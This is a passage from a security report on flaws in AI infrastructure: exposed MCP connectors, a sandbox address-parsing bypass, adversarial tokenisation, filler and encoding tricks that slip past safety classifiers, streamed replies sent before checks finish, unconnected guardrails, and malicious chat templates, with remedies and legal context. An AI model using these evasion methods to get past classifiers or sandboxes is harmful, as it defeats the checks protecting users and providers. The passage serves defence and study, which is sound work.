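Nginx UI, a program for managing web servers, had an MCP connector with two endpoints. One required a login and checked the caller's IP address against a list of allowed addresses, but the other checked only the list. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33032 Detail*, the list was empty by default, and an empty list let anyone connect. A stranger could then change the server's settings or restart it without going through a model.

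Rapid7 (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 and reports that the developers patched it on 15 March 2026. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by 13 April. Corgea's *nginx-ui's Unauthenticated MCP Endpoint Allows Remote Nginx Takeover* recommends adding the login check to the second address and treating an empty list as a ban on everyone. The finder and the official record disagreed about which version contained the patch, and Rapid7 advised installing the newest version.

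A later repair made mcp-router, a program that gives access to several connectors at once, fail closed. It used to accept connections from any computer without a password unless its operator required one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81094* (2026) explains that the repaired version by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If the operator opens it to other computers without setting a token, it will not start.

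Connectors have also reintroduced SQL injection. Akamai found flaws in connectors for three database products, and one of the connectors put unchecked input into database commands. Parameterised queries, described at the start of this report, prevent such injection even when a model writes the values.

### When the check and the model read different text

Guan found a second flaw in Claude Code's sandbox. The filter approved a web address because it ended in the name of a permitted site, but the operating system stopped reading at a special character in the middle and connected to a different site. Anthropic says it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it in April 2026. The general remedy is to convert the input into one standard form, check that form, and pass on exactly what the check approved.

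Classifiers can have the same problem, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) found that unusual splits helped harmful requests get past two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, with ShieldGemma missing most of them. A provider can largely prevent this by accepting only text and splitting it into tokens itself.

Adding harmless text to a malicious prompt can also change the score a classifier gives it. In one test in *Prompt Overflow* (2026), a small classifier called Prompt Guard gave a malicious prompt a risk score of 0.05 with one kind of filler and 0.66 with the same amount of another. This is partly a weakness of the classifier, but code can make it worse. If the software cuts a long prompt to fit the classifier but sends the full prompt to the model, the model receives text that the classifier hasn't checked.

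Encoded text can get past a classifier that cannot decode it and reach a model that can. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a test that needs little computation. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into pieces called tokens, break encoded text into many more and shorter pieces than ordinary writing, so software can calculate the characters per token and block prompts with an unusually low number. The test might also flag legitimate text in rare languages or unusual formats, so a provider would have to try it on real traffic first.

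These results come from tests on classifiers. No major provider seems to have publicly reported an incident in which such a mismatch let a jailbreak through.

### Replies that arrive before the verdict

Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the software sends each piece to the user and the classifier at the same time, the user may receive harmful text before the classifier flags it. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the check takes two seconds, the user will have received about 100 tokens, or some 75 words, before the software can stop. Deleting the text from the screen does not help if the user's own program has already saved it.

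Waiting for the complete answer avoids this but makes the product slower. Checking it piece by piece is faster, but *FreoStream* (2026) notes that classifiers that work this way lack the full context. They tend to block sensitive but harmless answers and miss harm that is only implied. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) discusses a compromise in which the software holds back the latest piece until its check is complete.

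The choice is easier when the model requests an action, because a tool can't run until it has the complete request. The software can therefore check the whole request first with little extra delay.

### Checks that nobody connected

A safeguard can also run correctly and have no effect. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 cases in 11 software projects in which a safety check missed the relevant data or its result never reached the decision. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to applications, a detector correctly reported forbidden text, but the software did not pass the result to the part that blocks answers, so the text went through.

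In eight of the cases, developers added a new way of sending or receiving data (images, a newer request format or streamed replies) without extending their policy for ordinary messages to it. One case concerned streaming in LiteLLM, which applications use to call models from many companies. Applications with this error work normally, so their developers have little reason to suspect anything.

Liao tests for this with a harmless marker, such as a fake password, that the safeguard should catch. The tester puts the marker only in the new channel, then checks whether the safeguard detects it and whether the software blocks it. The second check is needed because the NeMo detector would have passed the first. Developers could run this test automatically after every change.

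Liao chose cases that had a public fix and could be reliably reproduced in a test. The 18 cases therefore don't show how common the problem is, and they leave out closed products that companies fixed without telling anyone.

There is even less evidence for resellers. Kriminal, the service that sells Grok with a jailbreak prompt, abused an interface that may have been working as intended. There seems to be no public case in which a provider's classifier protected its own product but was missing from a reseller's connection. A provider can reduce the risk by placing the classifier next to the model, where requests from every route have to pass through it. Anthropic's proposed loader would go further by running the model only on requests that a classifier has signed. If someone forgot to connect the classifier, the product would stop working and the developers would soon find out.

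### Model files that can run code

Developers often download models that other people have published, and some model file formats can contain programs as well as numbers. A file in Python's older pickle format can run code as soon as someone opens it, so many publishers have moved to safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of them.

The chat template can be dangerous too, because it is a small program. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, described an attack on SGLang, which companies use to run open-weight models. The attacker publishes a model file with a malicious template. Once a victim loads the model, a certain type of request makes SGLang process the template and run the attacker's code on the server.

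SGLang broke the rule against trusting outside input by giving a downloaded template the full powers of Python. CERT/CC recommends using a restricted version of the template software that blocks such code. CERT/CC got no response from SGLang's developers, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as vulnerable, which suggests that the developers later fixed the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) notes that two similar programs, llama_cpp_python and vLLM, had already needed fixes for the same kind of mistake.

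In a separate notice, CERT/CC describes six more flaws in SGLang. Most require no login, and one lets an attacker copy the model's weights. A company could encrypt its stored weights and still have them stolen through the program that has to decrypt and run them.

A restricted template can still do harm without running outside code. For example, an altered template could add an instruction to the system message or put a user's words in the wrong role, and the developer would find nothing wrong with the weights.

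Digital signatures help detect such changes. The publisher computes a hash of the files and signs it, and the developer's software verifies the signature before loading anything. The signature has to cover the template, tokeniser and settings as well as the weights, or an attacker can alter whatever it leaves out. A dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious model.

### What formal verification adds

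Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It used to take too much work to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Language models are reducing the cost of proving security properties of code. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of such properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. One proof, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

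None of the main flaws in this section was a memory error, so proving the code memory-safe would not have ruled them out. To do that, someone would first have had to specify a different property to prove.

| Flaw | A property that developers could try to prove | Would it have prevented the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Ordinary data is still ordinary data after saving and loading | Yes |
| Nginx UI | No tool runs unless the caller has logged in | Yes |
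| Claude Code's sandbox | An empty list permits no connections | Yes |
| Claude Code's command list | Only commands on the list run without approval | No, because ping was on the list |
| EchoLeak | No image address in an answer contains private data | Yes, if the designers had thought of images |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that developers pair automatically written policies with proofs that the policies enforce the intended limits. Those proofs would help with mistakes in translating a rule into code, but someone still has to choose the right rule, as the fourth row shows.

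Nobody can define a jailbreak precisely enough to verify that software blocks it. A fully verified gateway would check the user's key, apply the usage limit, place the message in the correct role and deliver it to the model unchanged. It would do the same with a persuasive argument for explaining how to make a toxin, and the outcome would then depend on the model and its classifiers.

### What standards and laws require

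Two official guides, both voluntary, cover most of these coding errors. NIST's SP 800-218A, published in 2024, adds advice on AI to NIST's general framework for secure software development. It recommends validating prompts and outputs, and encoding them so that they cannot run as unauthorised code. This advice applies directly to the LangChain flaw. The 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, led by the UK's NCSC and endorsed by agencies from 18 countries, recommend restricting the actions an AI system can trigger and choosing secure settings by default.

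ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard developed from a British code of practice. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal and addresses risks including indirect prompt injection. Its requirements are worded as obligations, but a standard normally binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. This wording fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, which usually come from authorised users. The article also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which could include jailbreaks, though it does not name them.

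The 2024 text of the Act applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Companies need to check how the postponement affects their systems before relying on either date.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of them. Providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act gave providers until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply, and allowed the Commission to fine providers from August 2026.

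A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets providers show that they comply. It explicitly calls for safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaking, but sets no fixed threshold. Article 55 applies only to the model's provider, so it places no duty on another company that writes a faulty connector or forgets to pass on a classifier's result.
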